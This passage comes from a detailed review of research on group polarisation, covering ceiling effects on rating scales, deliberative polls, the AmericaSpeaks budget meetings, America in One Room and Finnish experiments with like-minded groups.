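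Moscovici and Zavalloni's French pupils averaged 0.9 on de Gaulle before discussion and about 1.2 after it. Turner reproduces both figures with an underlying mean that stays at 1.2 while the standard deviation falls from 2.50 to 1.09. Before discussion, (2.5 − 1.2)/2.50 = 0.52 and Φ(0.52) is about 0.70, so 30% of answers are at +3. Another 7% are at −3. Many more views lie beyond the top of the scale than beyond the bottom, so cutting off both tails lowers the recorded average from 1.2 to 0.9. After discussion, only 12% of answers are at +3 and almost none are at −3, so the scale cuts off very little and the recorded average is close to the underlying mean.

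A ceiling can also exaggerate a real shift. *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* (Turner and Smaldino, 2020) simulated 25 people influencing one another, and those with extreme views were harder to move. The simulated groups polarised even when the researchers recorded their views exactly, but rounding the views to a seven-point scale inflated the shift.

### The tally of ten studies

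Turner applied the model to ten influential studies published between 1969 and 2010. For each experimental condition, Turner searched for one underlying mean and two spreads that reproduced the published averages, and called the result "plausibly false" if the search found a believable solution. Besides several studies already discussed, the ten include two 1990 tests of self-categorisation theory, one by Dominic Abrams and colleagues and one by Michael Hogg and colleagues, and a 1975 study by Myers.

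| Study | "Plausibly false" | Conditions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, 1969 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Myers and Bishop, 1970 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Burnstein and Vinokur, 1973 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Burnstein and Vinokur, 1975 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Myers, 1975 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Abrams and colleagues, 1990 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Hogg and colleagues, 1990 | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| Friedkin, 1999 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
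| Krizan and Baron | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Colorado experiment, 2010 version | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| Total as Turner gives it | 55 | 60 | 92% |

The rows actually add up to 57 of 64, or 89%, and the chapter's text gives 62 conditions. These discrepancies don't matter much for the argument, but a journal's reviewers would probably have caught them. The thesis lists the chapter as a paper in preparation, and there seems to be no published version. Neurotree's *Matthew Turner, PhD* includes later papers by Turner but not this one, though its list may be incomplete.

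The tally also counts some results that were never convincing evidence of polarisation, so showing that they could be artefacts does not overturn a positive finding. Turner notes elsewhere in the thesis that several of Friedkin's shifts had confidence intervals that included zero.

### What "plausibly false" means

"Plausibly false" means the published averages cannot rule out convergence, which is a much weaker claim than that no shift occurred. Turner calls the 92% a worst case. But the chapter also says simple conformity explains at least half of the detections in every paper, which doesn't follow.

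The test is very easy to fail because Turner can adjust three numbers, the underlying mean and the two spreads, to match only two published averages. If the initial spread is wide enough, nearly everyone marks one end of the scale or the other, in almost equal numbers, so the recorded average falls close to the midpoint. Given a suitable initial spread, convergence alone can therefore account for almost any outward shift, as long as the average stays on one side of the midpoint. Whether it does depends on how spread out people's views really were.

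The version of the Colorado experiment published as *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) allows a rough check against the recorded spread within groups. The median spread was 1.17 points before discussion and 0.69 after. The next table applies Turner's formula to the six Colorado results, in order of size. It gives one solution for each result, and assuming different underlying means would change the spreads somewhat.

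| City and question | Shift, share of scale | Unchanged underlying mean | Spread needed before | Spread needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder, climate treaty | 2.8% | 9.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Colorado Springs, civil unions | 3.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Boulder, civil unions | 5.2% | 9.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Boulder, affirmative action | 6.3% | 6.4 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| Colorado Springs, affirmative action | 13.7% | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
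| Colorado Springs, climate treaty | 24.0% | 2.9 | 25 | 1.5 |

The spreads needed for the three smallest shifts are realistic. They are a little wider than the typical spread within a group, which is expected because they also include differences between groups. Convergence could easily have produced these three results.

The other three are much harder to explain this way. For Boulder's shift on affirmative action, 69% of participants would have had to start at either 1 or 10. For Colorado Springs' shift on the climate treaty, the figure is 87%, whereas Sunstein says that most of the conservatives there started out neutral. The treaty result is almost certainly the one that Turner could not reproduce. The three shifts that convergence explains comfortably make up only about a fifth of the total movement in the experiment, so the objection removes the small shifts and leaves most of the large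 ones. (The large ones still have the experiment's other problems, such as the lack of a control group.)

Turner counts both French results as plausibly false, but here too the objection is far more persuasive for one of them, the shift on de Gaulle. That shift requires an initial spread of opinion that seems possible for a divisive president. To explain the shift on Americans, from −0.61 to −1.09, the initial standard deviation would have to be about 3.9, with more than half of all answers at −3 or +3. That proportion seems high for pupils who were only mildly unfavourable on average.

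The model is also an awkward fit for choice dilemmas, which Krizan and Baron used in all ten of their conditions. A bell curve has no limits, but an answer to a choice dilemma is the chance of success a person demands, which must lie between 0% and 100%, so there is little room for hidden views beyond the ends of the scale. Turner could reply that the underlying view is a general willingness to take risks, which has no obvious limit, but the case for a large hidden tail is still weaker here than for attitudes to a politician.

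The original answers would settle most of this, because they would show how many people marked the last option before discussion. Turner recommends an ordered probit model, which estimates the underlying mean and spread from the number of people who chose each option. Comparing medians before and after discussion would be simpler, since the middle person's view stays the same in Turner's model and the recorded median should too. Turner did not have the original data from any of the ten studies. For the smaller shifts, the objection will stand until somebody finds those data or repeats the experiments.

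### People in the same group are not independent

Turner also questions how certain the published results are. Many studies pooled everyone's answers and applied a t-test, which estimates how likely chance is to produce a difference as large as the one observed. The usual version treats each person's answer as independent evidence, but the members of a group have heard the same arguments and often agreed on the same answer. If one persuasive person moves the other three, the researcher counts one event several times.

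A standard formula shows how much this matters. If N people talk in groups of size m, they provide about as much evidence as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. Here ρ measures how similar the shifts are within a group, from 0 (no more alike than those of strangers) to 1 (identical). Forty people in ten groups of four are worth 40 independent people if ρ is 0, 16 if ρ is 0.5 and only 10 if ρ is 1. With ρ at 0.5, the true margin of error is about 1.6 times the one that the researcher calculates, which is enough to turn many a significant result into an inconclusive one.

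Pooling answers to different statements causes a similar problem. Moscovici and Zavalloni averaged answers to 11 statements about de Gaulle, and another 11 might have produced a different shift, just as changing the choice dilemmas can turn a risky shift into a cautious one. A sound analysis has to allow for differences between statements as well as between groups.

Unlike the ceiling, this fault does not by itself bias the average shift. It makes each study's result less certain, which matters most for an experiment with few groups and less for a pattern that recurs across many independent experiments. The simplest remedy is to calculate one shift per group and treat the groups as the sample. This does not remove a ceiling, so the most useful experiments for answering Turner are those in which few people start at the end of the scale or the scale has no upper end.

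### Jury awards in dollars

Dollar awards seem to avoid the ceiling, because a jury can award any amount. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports on over 3,000 people in more than 500 mock juries, compared with the 300 juries in Sunstein's account. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of what their members had wanted beforehand, which the researchers call a "severity shift".

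When a scale has no upper limit, a few people may name enormous sums. Suppose six jurors favour awards of $100,000, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $5 million. The median is $250,000, but the average is about $1.03 million. If the jurors settle on the average, their award will be about four times the median, even if nobody has made an argument. Some of the severity shift could therefore be convergence on an average that was already high before discussion.

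Another reason dollar awards are a poor test of group polarisation is that they have no neutral midpoint, so it is hard to say which side a jury started on. If a jury initially wants a low award and ends up with a higher one, the amounts alone cannot show whether it has become more extreme or more moderate.

The same juries' punishment ratings are better evidence against Turner's explanation, even though they are on a bounded scale, because juries with low starting medians tended to go lower and those with high ones higher. The starting medians do not depend on how far the most extreme jurors' views lie beyond the end of the scale. If underlying views are symmetrical, as Turner assumes, convergence on the average does not explain this outward movement. But the ratings after discussion were joint verdicts, so they can't show that the jurors had privately become more extreme.

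### Groups that start with the same view

Convergence can do very little in a group whose members already agree. Mäs and Flache's 2013 experiment came close to this case. As Turner and Smaldino describe it, participants had to say whether town A or town B was the better place for a new leisure centre. The researchers had written six arguments for each town. They gave each member of the A group two arguments for A and one for B, and did the reverse in the B group. Everyone in a group received the same argument for the other side.

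The participants then exchanged arguments in pairs, by computer, over seven rounds. In each round they chose one of their arguments to send to their partner. They exchanged with the three other members of their own group first and then with the four members of the opposing group.

If a person's opinion is the number of arguments they know for A minus the number for B, divided by the total, then 1 is complete support for A. Every member of the A group knows two arguments for A and one for B, so they all start at (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Learning three new arguments for A would move a member to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Members can't learn a new argument for B from one another, because they all know the same one. Real participants may have found some arguments more convincing than others, so they would not all have started at exactly the same point. But most of them should have started close to one another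 and well short of the end of the scale.

Each group's average became more extreme during discussion, as persuasive arguments theory predicts, and a ceiling is an unlikely explanation. But Turner and Smaldino's simulation, which is based on the assumption that extreme views are harder to change, also reproduces the shift, so the experiment does not prove that arguments caused it. The experiment is also a poor guide to how far ordinary conversations push people, because the researchers chose the arguments and made sure that nearly all the unfamiliar ones within a group were on the same side.

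### Bets on American football

The online betting experiment used groups as its sample and let members talk more as they ordinarily would. In *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) recruited knowledgeable National Football League (NFL) fans and put them in groups of three who had all backed the same team. Each person could bet $0 to $7 of a bonus that would go to charity. They chatted by text for 20 to 30 minutes and then placed their final bets individually.

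The bets were against a point spread, which is the margin by which bookmakers expect the favourite to win. If the spread is 8 points, a bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by more than 8, and a bet on the underdog pays if it wins the game or loses by less than 8. Bookmakers set the spread to make both bets equally attractive.

The researchers chose groups whose middle member had bet $3 or $4 and whose other members were at roughly equal distances on either side. The average bet therefore started close to the middle of the scale. The results below cover the 160 groups whose members all ended on the same bet.

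| Groups | Number | Average shift | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed the favourite | 104 | +$1.44 | 20.6% |
| Favourite, bets initially $7 apart | 60 | +$1.82 | 26.0% |
| Favourite, bets initially $3 to $5 apart | 44 | +$0.92 | 13.1% |
| Backed the underdog | 56 | +$0.19 | 2.7% |

In groups that were $7 apart, one person had bet the $7 maximum and might have wanted to bet more, so Turner's objection could apply to them. But in the groups with less disagreement, the highest bet was $5 or $6, so the ceiling had not limited anyone's bet. Those of these groups that backed the favourite still raised their average bet by $0.92 (standard error $0.24). This is some of the best evidence that a group's recorded average can become more extreme without a ceiling effect.

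The underdog groups used the same scale and started with similar bets, but their small rise was not statistically significant. If the scale alone had produced the shift among the favourite's supporters, it should have produced one in the underdog groups too, unless the favourite's supporters were much more likely to want bets above $7.

Leaving out groups that did not reach agreement could have exaggerated the shift. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) analysed 65 groups drawn from nurses, students and homemakers. Groups that reached consensus polarised, while groups that started with similar views but failed to agree moderated. Gabbay and colleagues left out 37 groups for lack of consensus. If none of these had shifted, the average shift over all 197 groups would be about $0.81, compared with $1.00 in the 160 that agreed. To cancel the overall shift, the 37 groups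 would have had to cut their bets by more than $4.30 on average, which was impossible because no group started with an average bet above $4.

The experiment also had no control group that placed bets twice without talking, so news about the teams in the two or three days between bets could have made people more confident in the favourite. Some fans took part in more than one week, so the groups were not completely independent.

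The difference between favourites and underdogs is still a problem for the claim that like-minded groups always polarise. Gabbay and colleagues think it arises because fans find it easier to discuss who will win than whether a team will beat the spread. Supporters of the favourite mostly agree that their team will win, so the two boldest bettors are close in confidence and form a majority. Supporters of the underdog may disagree about whether their team will win, since it can lose the game and still win them the bet. Their middle member is about equally far from the other two, and so is as likely to side with the cautious one as with the bold one.

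The same researchers' mathematical model, which Gabbay (2019) presents again in *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment*, shows how a majority of two can hold its position. In the model, people mostly accept messages from those close to their own view, and each message they accept makes them less open to distant ones. Two members who agree early therefore become hard for the third to persuade. The group converges on the position of whichever pair agrees first, not on its underlying average, as Turner's objection assumes. Agreement itself can then make the underlying average more extreme, even if extreme members are no more stubborn or influential than the others.

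## Deliberative polls and budget town halls

In most of the experiments so far, people on the same side of a question talked without any balanced information, and they often had to agree on an answer. Since the 1990s, political scientists have also collected data on discussions in which strangers with opposing views spend a day or more on a question with help from moderators and experts. Participants in these discussions show no general tendency to polarise. It is hard to establish why, because the discussions differ from the laboratory task in many ways at once.

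### What participants do

The political scientist James Fishkin introduced the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time to study it. Organisers first survey a random sample of citizens. They then bring the sample together, usually for a weekend, and hand out briefing materials that people with opposing views have checked for balance. To attract more than political enthusiasts, they pay participants and cover their travel.

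At the event, the organisers randomly assign people to groups of about 15. They train each group's moderator not to express opinions, as *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) explains. Between discussions, the groups question a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Before going home, everyone confidentially fills in the original questionnaire again.

The groups don't have to agree. They take no votes, and moderators discourage people from saying which policy they prefer, though anyone may argue that a policy would be expensive or unfair. The second measurement therefore records private answers, and participants face less pressure to conform than those in Colorado, where groups had 15 minutes to reach a verdict using only what their members already knew.

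### The results of 21 polls

In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues combined 21 deliberative polls from 1994 to 2009, with about 6,000 participants. Eleven took place in the United States and five in Britain, and the topics ranged from the British monarchy to electricity supply in West Texas. The unit of analysis is one group's discussion of one issue, which gives 2,601 cases in all. A poll with 15 groups and four issues, for example, contributes 60 cases.

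Groups polarised in 45.4% of these cases and moderated in nearly all of the others. The average shift was 2.2% of the scale towards the middle, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. A group of 20 would shift by about this much if four or five members each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle and nobody else moved.

Participants changed their answers a great deal, even though the average net shift was close to zero. Individual answers moved by an average of 20% of the scale, and group averages moved by 9.2%, counting movement in either direction. Averaged over all cases, outward and inward movement must add up to 9.2 points and differ by 2.2, which gives 3.5 points outwards and 5.7 inwards. Dividing by the share of cases of each kind gives an estimated typical shift of about 8% of the scale for groups that polarised and 10% for groups that moderated. Some of this movement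 is noise, but 8% is as large as any shift in the French experiment.

Luskin and colleagues also tested whether groups moved towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members. They found almost no sign of this, which counts against one version of the theory that unequal influence drives these shifts.

Views within groups converged in 59.5% of cases, but only slightly. Groups that converged more also tended to polarise more (correlation 0.36), as we would expect if both changes sometimes come from dissenters giving way. Discussion may not have caused all of the convergence. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two large online deliberative polls with control groups that answered the survey twice without deliberating. The controls' views converged on 69 of 71 questions in one poll and 43 of 44 in the other. Among those who deliberated, the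 spread of views rose on 28 questions in the first poll and four in the second, so discussion sometimes increased disagreement that would otherwise have shrunk a little.

Luskin and colleagues compare polls by country and by whether they took place online, neither of which makes much difference. It would be most useful to compare groups that started near neutral with groups that started far from it, but they do not do this. Starting position matters because the formula is slightly biased towards moderation near the midpoint. If noise typically shifts a group's average by 3% of the scale, a group whose settled average is exactly neutral would appear to moderate by about 2.4%. If many groups started close to neutral, the small average moderation in these polls could therefore be partly an artefact.

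### Random seating at the budget meetings

Fishkin co-wrote that analysis, so evidence from a separate team about a different event is valuable. On 26 June 2010, the organisation AmericaSpeaks held simultaneous meetings in 19 American cities on how to reduce the federal budget deficit. Participants spent the day reading balanced material, watching videos and talking at tables of about ten, each with a neutral moderator. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) analysed surveys from 2,793 participants at 339 tables.

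As people arrived, the organisers handed out table numbers from a shuffled pack of cards. Two equally conservative people could therefore read the same material and watch the same videos, but sit at different tables, one with liberals and the other with conservatives. If those seated with conservatives consistently ended the day further to the right than those seated with liberals, their tablemates must have been the reason. Without random seating, conservatives who were already moving right might have chosen to sit together.

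The surveys asked about six ways to cut the deficit, such as taxing the rich or cutting military spending, with five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Someone who ticks "agree" in the morning and "strongly agree" in the evening may have changed their mind, or may simply have ticked a different box. Esterling and colleagues therefore treat each answer as a sum:

answer = general left–right outlook + view on this particular policy + noise

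The researchers estimate a person's outlook from four questions on which liberals and conservatives usually disagree, so a stray answer to one question has little effect. To detect changes of mind about a particular policy, they look for shifts that people at the same table share after allowing for outlook. Random errors by ten strangers would not tend to go in the same direction, so a shared shift is evidence of persuasion.

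Esterling and colleagues found two kinds of persuasion. People at more conservative tables moved to the right, and people at more liberal tables moved to the left. The researchers call this effect "substantively quite large" and plot it as curves. Tablemates also moved together on individual policies, regardless of their ideology.

To test for polarisation, the model includes a term that lets the curve bend. If like-minded company had an extra polarising effect, conservatives would move disproportionately far right as their tables became more conservative, and liberals would move disproportionately far left as theirs became more liberal. The estimated bends were small, not statistically significant and, if anything, in the opposite direction. A table's ideological diversity had no significant effect either. The results held up in data from another AmericaSpeaks meeting, held in 2007 on health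 care in California.

The findings depend considerably on the statistical model. In a simpler regression on the raw answers, tablemates' views had a significant effect on only two of the six policies, and on none after a correction for the six tests. Esterling and colleagues attribute this to noise in the raw answers, which is plausible. The participants were also volunteers, and 22% of those who completed the morning survey did not complete the evening one.

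A larger problem is that a straight line does not rule out group polarisation as psychologists define it. Take a simplified version of the model, with 0 as the neutral point:

view after = a × own view before + b × tablemates' average before

Averaging this over everyone at a table gives a new table average of (a + b) times the old one. Suppose a table's average starts at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, and b is 0.3. If a is 0.8, the average rises to 0.55, so the table has polarised. If a is 0.7, the average stays at 0.5 while the members converge. If a is 0.6, the average falls to 0.45, so the table has moderated. Tablemates have the same influence in all three cases, and all three lines are straight.

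Esterling and colleagues therefore have good evidence that people are not especially susceptible to others on their own side. But tables that leaned one way could still have become more extreme, simply because everyone responds to the views around them. We would need to know whether a + b was greater than 1 to tell.

### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas in September 2019, a few months before the presidential primaries. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending.

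The organisers singled out 26 proposals on which the parties were deeply divided, with at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. The parties moved closer together on 22 of these, and the narrowing was statistically significant on 20 (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). The control group hardly changed. Members of each party also grew considerably warmer towards the other.

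The next table shows average ratings for six of the proposals, including some of the largest changes. The last column weights the two parties equally and excludes independents.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.30 → 2.44 | 7.90 → 5.32 | 4.60 → 2.88 | 5.60 → 3.88 |
| Keep protections for immigrants who arrived as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 | 6.69 → 7.68 |
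| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 | 5.79 → 4.46 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 | 4.75 → 2.43 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 | 4.70 → 3.78 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 | 5.70 → 7.36 |

The parties rarely both moved toward the middle. On each of these proposals, one party shifted toward the other's position, while the other became more extreme or hardly moved. For example, Democrats turned against the savings bonds, and Republicans, who already opposed them, became more strongly opposed.

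The average opinion of the two parties polarised on four of the six proposals and moved to the opposite side of the scale on the other two. The shift on savings bonds was 23% of the scale, far larger than those in the early attitude experiments. Opposing camps moved closer together while the overall average became more extreme, as in Vinokur and Burnstein's divided groups.

People who had started at 0 or 10 became less extreme on all 26 proposals. The limits of the scale and regression to the mean would produce some of this change without any discussion. But both also affected the control group's extreme members, and the changes remained significant on all 26 proposals after the researchers allowed for the controls' changes.

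### What lasted

To see whether the changes persisted, Fishkin and colleagues surveyed participants again in July 2020, ten months after the event. They combined responses to the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
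| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants began slightly liberal in every area. On the economy they moved towards the middle, but in the other four they moved further left, by about 12% of the scale on immigration and 10% on foreign policy. These are averages for the whole sample, but most groups must have started fairly close to them because the organisers assigned people at random. Mixed groups given balanced reading can evidently still shift substantially further from the middle on some issues.

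Persuasive arguments theory offers a simple explanation, because giving both sides equal space does not make their arguments equally new or convincing. Alternatively, the materials or the experts may have been less balanced than the organisers intended. In either case, we cannot predict what will happen on any particular issue from Luskin and colleagues' average of nearly zero over many issues.

Most of the changes had faded by the following summer. Participants had kept less than a third of their shift on immigration and about a sixth on foreign policy. They had kept nearly all of their small shift on health care, but Fishkin and colleagues report that the long-term effects seem to disappear when participants are compared with the control group.

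One difference remained shortly before the 2020 election, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points among the controls. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the weekend made people more politically engaged and so had a lasting effect on how they voted. This is possible, but such a large gap is surprising given that views on policy had mostly returned to where they started. People willing to give up a long weekend for politics may also differ from the controls in ways that affect how they respond to a campaign.

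### Do mixed groups test the claim?

The main objection to using this evidence against group polarisation is that the claim is about like-minded people. Lamm and colleagues excluded evenly divided groups in 1973, and Sunstein's "law" excludes them too. On this view, deliberative polls show only that mixing people prevents polarisation.

Random assignment produces some one-sided groups by chance, as defenders of deliberation point out, but few of them will be completely one-sided. If liberals and conservatives are equally common, a table of ten has about an 11% chance of splitting 8–2 or more unevenly, and only a 0.2% chance of having everyone on the same side. Among 339 tables, we would expect about 37 of the first kind and fewer than one of the second. The budget meetings probably had more one-sided tables than this, because the organisers randomised within each city and some cities lean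 heavily one way. In a city where 70% of participants are liberal, about 3% of tables would be entirely liberal.

The lopsided tables at the budget meetings are therefore useful evidence about groups with a clear majority, but much weaker evidence about groups with no dissenters. Two conservatives among eight liberals can still raise objections that the liberals would not have raised on their own, especially when a moderator makes sure everyone speaks.

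Deliberative polls do settle one version of the dispute, which is whether Myers and Lamm's later rule holds regardless of who is in the group or how they talk. The rule covers any group whose average leans one way, and almost every group at a deliberative poll meets that condition. If the rule held that generally, well over half of the 2,601 cases would have polarised.

Opinion on many issues is lopsided before discussion starts. If 85% of the public supports a proposal, about 9% of random groups of 15 will contain no opponents. Luskin and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could identify the groups that began unanimous and check which way they moved. If they did not become more extreme, it would still be unclear whether the moderators, the reading, the experts or the lack of a joint decision was responsible. Separating these explanations requires experiments that put like-minded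 people together under deliberative rules, which Finnish researchers have run.

Luskin and colleagues' explanation is that participants in deliberative polls weigh the merits of the arguments, while everyday talk is mostly about winning approval and avoiding conflict. They suggest treating strong polarisation as a sign that a discussion was not very deliberative. That may be a useful warning to organisers, but it can't also support the claim that deliberation does not polarise, because no result could contradict that claim if polarised discussions do not count as deliberation.

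The balance of what people say in a discussion seems to affect how their views shift. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 online groups at American colleges and universities as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). Groups whose statements averaged 1.5 shifted about 0.8 points further towards support, on a scale from 0 to 10, than groups that averaged 1. Even members who had said nothing about the proposal shifted in the same direction, by about three-quarters as much. This is only a correlation, since people already persuaded by the briefing materials would both speak in favour and change their answers. But it fits the budget meetings, where random seating provides better evidence that tablemates caused the shifts.

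Supportive statements were associated with larger shifts when speakers backed them up with examples or anecdotes, but not when speakers raised something new. This fits poorly with persuasive arguments theory, which predicts that only unfamiliar arguments change people's minds. However, the model classified points by whether they were new to the conversation, and everyone listening could already have known them.

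### Designing public deliberation

Random seating is easy to arrange, and it prevents friends and allies from forming one-sided tables. But it can only spread out the views that people bring. If a council recruits through an environmental charity, every table at its meeting on traffic will probably lean the same way, even if it assigns seats at random. Recruitment therefore matters more than seating, and organisers should check the range of opinion before the event.

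The number of groups matters too. If people's final views depend partly on who sits at their table, one panel can reach a conclusion that another panel from the same city would have rejected. A citizens' jury runs this risk because it is a single panel, typically of at most two dozen members, that tries to agree on recommendations. The risk is much smaller at an event with 30 separate tables, because groups that lean in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

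Confidential questionnaires before and after the discussion are worthwhile even when a group has to reach a joint decision, because they show whether members changed their minds. The case for avoiding joint decisions altogether is weaker. Luskin and colleagues reasonably believe that deliberative polls help to prevent polarisation by not requiring a joint decision, but they have no polls that did require one for comparison.

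The follow-up to America in One Room suggests that governments should use the results of a deliberative poll soon after the event, as advice from people who have just studied the question. A weekend of discussion is unlikely to change the participants' politics permanently, and far too few people take part to shift national opinion. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues consider whether automated moderators could extend deliberation to many more people. The online polls that Goyal and colleagues studied already use software to run a queue of speakers and give each of them up to 45 seconds. To include many more people, organisers would probably have to rely on volunteers instead of a random sample, but software could still assign them to groups with a mixture of views.

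## Experiments that assign people to like-minded or mixed groups

People mostly choose whom they talk politics with, so it is hard to tell from everyday life how like-minded company affects them. Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, report a British survey in which people rated how warmly they felt towards the Conservative and Labour parties on 100-point scales. Conservatives who thought almost all their friends voted Conservative favoured their own party over Labour by over 20 points more than Conservatives with an even mixture of friends did. The pattern among Labour supporters was similar. One-sided friendships may have caused the difference, but people with strong feelings may also seek out friends who share them, or lose friends who don't.

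Random assignment separates the effect of people's company from their choice of friends, which the survey cannot do. Researchers take people from the same camp and randomly assign them to talk with their own side or to join a mixed group. Apart from chance, any difference that then appears between them must come from the company they were in. Hobolt and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind and found a difference of about 5 points. This doesn't show that the other 15 points are due to people choosing their friends, because half an hour with strangers has much less influence than years of friendship.

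As with the American judges, a difference between like-minded and mixed groups could arise because the mixed groups moderate rather than because the like-minded groups polarise. To establish polarisation, researchers therefore also need ratings from before and after the discussion, and preferably a control group.

### Immigration in Turku

In spring 2012, political scientists in Finland ran an experiment with like-minded groups, mixed groups and a control group. They posted a questionnaire to 12,000 randomly chosen adults in the Turku region, and 39% replied. Fourteen questions about immigration gave each person a score from 0 to 14, with higher scores for more favourable views. The researchers kept only opponents of immigration, who scored below 6.7, and supporters, who scored above 8.3.

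In the end, 207 people took part in the discussions, in five groups of opponents, ten groups of supporters and eleven mixed groups. Like-minded groups had six to nine members, and mixed groups had four people from each camp. A control group of 369 people only filled in questionnaires.

The researchers had wanted equal numbers from each side, but more than half of the opponents they invited did not attend. The absentees were also more hostile to immigration than those who came, so the experiment provides little evidence about the strongest opponents.

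Participants spent most of a day at the event. They first heard a briefing that covered basic facts, such as how many immigrants Finland had and how residence permits worked, but left out contentious statistics on crime and unemployment. A moderator then read out rules about respecting other people's opinions, justifying one's own and staying open to different views. Each member proposed a theme, and the group talked for a little over three hours, not counting lunch. The moderator stepped in if someone dominated or withdrew, and could suggest a theme when conversation slowed. Nobody told participants whether their group was like-minded or mixed.

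Opponents of immigration in like-minded groups moderated, becoming more favourable to it. Their average rose from 5.05 to 5.72, or 4.8% of the scale. The average for opponents in mixed groups rose from 4.33 to 6.12, or 12.8% of the scale. Supporters in like-minded groups polarised slightly, and supporters in mixed groups hardly changed.

The researchers concluded that deliberative norms can prevent the harm that like-minded discussion might otherwise do. But in the control group too, opponents became more favourable, by 0.49 points, and supporters became less favourable, by 0.51. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because the researchers had selected people whose views were away from the middle. The questionnaires may also have prompted some people to read up on immigration. The next table shows the participants' changes minus the controls' changes.

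| Participants | Change | Change among controls from the same camp | Difference | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents, like-minded groups | +0.67 | +0.49 | +0.18 | 1.3% |
| Opponents, mixed groups | +1.79 | +0.49 | +1.30 | 9.3% |
| Supporters, like-minded groups | Small rise | −0.51 | More than +0.51 | More than 3.6% |
| Supporters, mixed groups | About 0 | −0.51 | About +0.5 | About 3.6% |

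Most of the like-minded opponents' apparent shift towards tolerance also occurred among people who did not attend the event. The like-minded supporters polarised by more than half a point relative to their controls, about as much as groups in the classic attitude experiments. The comparison with controls is imperfect because the opponents who attended were milder than those who stayed away. They probably had less far to regress than the controls, so the true effect on them may be somewhat larger than 0.18. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence that like-minded opponents did not polarise than that talking to one another made them tolerant.

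All four differences are positive, so compared with the controls, discussion made people more favourable to immigration whichever camp they came from and whoever they talked to. This polarised supporters and moderated opponents, but the cause may have been the same. The researchers suggest that people find some arguments against immigration hard to defend when they have to give reasons in a discussion. Participants may also have wanted to look tolerant on a university campus, though the researchers doubt this, partly because the questionnaires were anonymous and partly because opponents in like-minded groups kept becoming more favourable after the event, reaching 6.15 three weeks later. Six of these 42 opponents had crossed to the favourable side by the end of the day, and 11 had done so by the follow-up. The control group had no follow-up survey, so we don't know how much of this later change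 would have happened anyway.

Seven of the ten groups of supporters became more extreme, but four of the five groups of opponents became more moderate. At most eight of the 15 like-minded groups therefore polarised, about as many as we would expect by chance.

Group composition still made a difference, with opponents moving much further towards the middle in groups that included supporters. Part of this difference was due to chance, because the opponents in mixed groups happened to start with more hostile views and so had more room to regress. But among opponents who started below 5, those in mixed groups still moved by over 2 points, compared with a little over 1.2 for those in like-minded groups.

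### Discussion with and without rules

Every group in Turku had a moderator and rules, so that experiment can't show whether these prevented polarisation. A second Finnish experiment varied them. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) sorted people by their attitudes towards a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned them to like-minded discussions with or without deliberative norms. Some groups met face to face and others online. Groups without deliberative norms polarised, while groups with them did not.

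*Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish"; Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the same project, so the two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence. In 2014, 187 Finnish speakers discussed the position of Swedish, Finland's other national language, which Finnish-speaking pupils have to study at school. Half of the groups had a moderator and rules. Under the rules, participants had to listen, let everyone speak, respect one another, be open to other views and give reasons that others could weigh. The moderator was supposed to stay neutral and intervene only if the discussion lost focus or stalled, or if somebody clearly broke the rules.

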